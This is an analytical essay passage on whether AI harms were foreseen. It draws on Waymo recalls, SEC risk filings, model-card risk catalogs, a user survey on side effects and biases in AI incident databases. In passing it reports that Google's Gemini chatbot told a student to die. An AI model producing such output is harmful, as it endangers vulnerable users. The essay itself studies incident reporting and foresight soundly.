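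NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a December 2025 recall over Waymo cars that stopped for school buses but sometimes drove on before the bus had turned off its flashing lights or pulled in its stop arm. Since the cars stopped, somebody had clearly foreseen that a car might pass a stopped school bus, but they missed that it might stop first and then drive on too soon.

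### When an old warning counts

It is harder to say whether anyone foresaw the problem behind another recall. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo cars on faster roads could slow down without stopping when they detected a flooded lane they might be unable to cross. As a temporary measure, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps.

Five years earlier, Saisubramanian (2021), in *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, had given the example of a self-driving car that can't avoid puddles, and so splashes pedestrians and gets damaged. This is a warning about water on the road, but it's a stretch to call it a warning about floods. Hindsight bias makes the two seem more alike than they are once we know about the recall. The recall itself is better evidence of foresight, because the cars detected the water and slowed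 down. Someone had probably thought of flooded lanes but underestimated how strongly the car needed to react. Similarly, the team at Grindsted foresaw the condenser blockage but judged it minor.

In two older cases, the designers may have overlooked something about the system's surroundings. In one, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. Manuals for ordinary vacuum cleaners have long told people to keep their hair away from the brushes, so the hazard was known, but that warning is meant for people who are awake. Saisubramanian lists cultural differences between users and developers among the reasons for incomplete models, and sleeping on the floor is a habit that a developer might not share.

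In the other case, seagulls stopped self-driving cars in Boston. No earlier written warning about gulls has turned up, though again, an engineer may have mentioned them in a meeting. Someone could have noticed the gulls by visiting the place, as with the badly aimed drain cocks at Grindsted.

Oregon State University's *Negative Side Effects* is a repository of cases from news articles and research papers. Its entries give the setting, the side effect, the place and the date. A collection like this would be much more useful for studying foresight if each entry also gave the earliest known warning.

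Judging whether anyone foresaw a side effect requires a rule for which warnings count. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) states that AI agents "will inevitably be involved in real-world incidents". This is true, but it would match any incident, so it can't show that anyone foresaw a particular one.

### What companies told their investors

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) directly compare companies' earlier warnings with later AI incidents. They collected 18,229 filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission from 328 companies that had provided or used an AI system involved in an incident. Companies registered with the Commission must tell investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Every filing has a date, which helps establish whether a warning came before the harm.

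The incidents came from three public databases and ran from January 2016 to September 2026. Of 9,001 incidents, 1,901 involved a company with suitable filings before and after the incident. For 865 of these, the researchers had to use the date a database gave for the incident. The harm may have begun earlier, so some filings counted as prior warnings may have come after it began. The results held under either way of dating. A language model assigned each incident, and each passage about AI risk, to one of 24 risk types, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. On a sample of 100 incidents, its labels agreed closely with a human coder's. An incident counted as previously disclosed if the company's latest annual filing, or a quarterly one since, contained a risk of the same type. If several companies were involved, a match for one of them was enough.

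| | Risk type disclosed before the incident | Not disclosed before |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed at the next filing | 845 | 99 |
| Not disclosed at the next filing | 7 | 950 |

So companies had disclosed the risk type beforehand for 852 of the 1,901 incidents, or 44.8%.

Two incidents from November 2024 involving Alphabet, Google's parent company, show what counts as a match between an incident and a disclosed risk. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet had disclosed a risk of that type in its filings both before and after the incident. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, but Alphabet disclosed no matching risk before or after. The Turkish case seems to fall outside the scope of the filings, which cover risks to investors, because harm to publishers in Turkey may not affect investors much. The lack of disclosure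 doesn't show that nobody at Google or in the Turkish press saw the danger.

The share of incidents that companies disclosed beforehand depends a lot on what counts as a match. When coders checked 94 of the incidents that companies had disclosed both before and after, they agreed in 89 cases that the matching passage described the harm. But almost half of those valid matches were general sentences about the company's AI as a whole. If such sentences didn't count, the share disclosed beforehand would fall from 45% to about 22%, assuming that the sample is typical. A looser rule that counted a warning about any AI harm would reduce the share of incidents with no match before or after from 50% to 26%.

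The kind of harm mattered even more. Companies had disclosed the risk type beforehand for 62% of system failures, such as errors and security attacks, but for only 1% of harms to society, such as disinformation and concentration of power. To check whether chance could explain this, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year, 1,000 times. The overall share stayed at 45%, almost inevitably, because each company kept the same warnings and mix of incidents. But the share for harms to society rose to 29%, so companies were leaving out these harms in particular. For system failures, the shuffled share was 54%, not far below the actual 62%. Much of the apparent success with system failures may therefore come from a few companies with long lists of warnings.

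Disclosure also varied widely between companies. Tesla had disclosed the risk type for 93% of its incidents, mostly because it had warned early about accidents involving driver assistance, while Amazon had done so for 8 of 150. Companies that provided the AI system had disclosed the risk beforehand in 58% of cases, compared with 24% for those that only used it. A company that buys a system may know less about how it fails. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that it may also rely on general warnings about defective products.

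The 44.8% figure does not measure the share of harms that companies foresaw, because companies evidently leave out of their filings many harms that they have already seen, or at least could have read about in the news. Once an incident has happened, nobody needs foresight to know that it can happen. If filings recorded everything a company knew about, nearly all the undisclosed risk types should have appeared in the next filing, but only 99 of 1,049 (9%) did. The missing warnings therefore reflect what companies consider important to investors, or are willing to admit, more than what they are able to imagine.

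The share of incidents that matched no company disclosure, before or after the incident, fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Some of this drop may reflect better foresight, but a company can also match more incidents by listing more types of risk. Something similar happened with cybersecurity. The regulator's 2011 guidance led companies to list the risk regardless of their exposure, and their warnings became a weaker guide to later breaches. Judging foresight would also require knowing how many of the listed risks turned out to be real.

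### Developers' and researchers' lists

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the risks that AI developers mention with 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on news reports. To find the risks developers mention, the researchers downloaded 461,181 model cards, the documents in which developers describe their AI models, from the website Hugging Face. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had no real content, usually because the developer had left the template unchanged. The rest contained 37,401 mentions of risks, many of them copies.

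| Category | Share of developers' risks | Share of researchers' risks | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and technical failures, which together made up 81% of their mentions but 51% of the incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups tend to overlook malicious use and misinformation, probably because these depend on how other people choose to use a system.

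That explanation is plausible, but the percentages can't show how many incidents anyone foresaw. Suppose a developer lists 25 risks, including "criminals will use this to fake a relative's voice and ask for money". If 200 such frauds follow, the developer has foreseen every one of them, although fraud makes up only 4% of the list. Conversely, one developer's warning that a video model "outputs realistic faces" falls in the right category for a deepfake scam but would hardly help anyone prevent one. The comparison also isn't limited to warnings written before the incidents. The model cards date from July 2024 or earlier, while the database includes incidents from many years before that.

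Expert lists also miss incidents they were never meant to cover, and these omissions are not failures of foresight. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares incidents with an expert ranking of the main security weaknesses in applications built on language models. It places 2,394 incidents, more than a third of those it labelled, outside the list's scope. They include facial recognition that misidentifies people and hiring tools that discriminate. Many are serious, but they were included partly because the researchers collected incidents using broad keywords such as "AI".

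### What users tolerate

Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein surveyed ordinary people about side effects in 2021. According to Saisubramanian's slides, they recruited 500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and invited 300 of them to answer questions about a robot vacuum cleaner and a self-driving car. They received 183 valid responses about each. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* gives results from what appears to be the same survey, but with 180 valid responses.

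The researchers told the participants that the household robot sprayed water on the wall while cleaning the floor, and that the car drove fast through potholes or braked hard at stop signs. About 77% said they would tolerate the wet wall, 88% the bumpy ride and 57% the hard braking. Roughly half said the side effects wouldn't affect their trust in the system, while 34% said their trust in the robot might suffer if the problem continued, and 43% said the same about the car.

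Most were also willing to help. About 74% would put a protective sheet on the surface at risk, and 92.5% would fit a sensor that detected potholes and limited the car's speed. About three fifths of those willing would pay for the equipment themselves, at $10 for the sheet and $50 for the sensor. People were also generally happy to give the system feedback and accept a longer route, which is encouraging for methods like the box-pushing robot's detour.

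The survey measures attitudes and tolerance but not foresight, because participants didn't have to think of the wet wall themselves. It does show that annotators who foresee the same effect may label it differently, since about a quarter of the participants wouldn't tolerate the water. To test foresight, the researchers could have added one question to the preliminary questionnaire, asking what a floor-cleaning robot might do wrong, and counted how many of the 500 people mentioned walls.

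### How an incident reaches the record

Incident databases are a poor sample for judging foresight, because they usually record a harm only after it has done damage or surprised someone. They leave out harms that someone foresaw and prevented, as do the records of chemical plants and hospitals. AI incident databases also rely largely on the news, so they tend to miss harms that the news didn't cover.

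Suppose 100 harms occur, and someone had foreseen 70 of them. If journalists report one in ten of the expected harms and half of the surprising ones, the database will contain 7 that someone foresaw and 15 that nobody did. It will then seem that people foresaw 32% of the harms, when they actually foresaw 70%. The bias can also go the other way. Journalists who already know about deepfake scams will probably find more of them, while a harm without a name may go unreported.

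Some harms are unlikely to become news. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that the records favour sudden and alarming events over harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Organisations also keep some incidents private. *RealHarm* (2025) acknowledges that this affects its own collection of 68 fully documented failures of language model applications, chosen from hundreds of candidates. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), underreporting is so serious that, for most forms of harm, a database probably gives a lower bound on the number of incidents even if it overcounts some of them.

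Editors of the AI Incident Database have nevertheless used it to judge foresight. Writing in *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, they noted that more than half of the recorded incidents involved harms to social and political systems, psychology or civil liberties. They attributed these harms to failures of imagination or of representation, and argued that more varied engineering teams could have avoided many of them. They may well be right, because people who have experienced discrimination are likely to think of it sooner. But a list of incidents isn't enough to tell whether the engineers failed to imagine the harms, or imagined them and released the product anyway. The editors also hoped the database would ensure that a failure of imagination happens only once. The Waymo recalls are a reason for doubt, since the problem came back even though the company had recorded it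 itself.

The databases could provide better evidence if researchers used them differently. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), the database accepts near misses, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, and separately collects "issues", which are harms that have not yet occurred or been detected. The OECD's monitor also records AI hazards alongside incidents. Researchers could take every issue and hazard recorded before a certain date, wait a few years, and count how many led to incidents. They could also count how many of the new incidents had a matching earlier entry. These counts would leave out private warnings and harms that someone prevented, but the predictions would all have been recorded before the outcomes were known.
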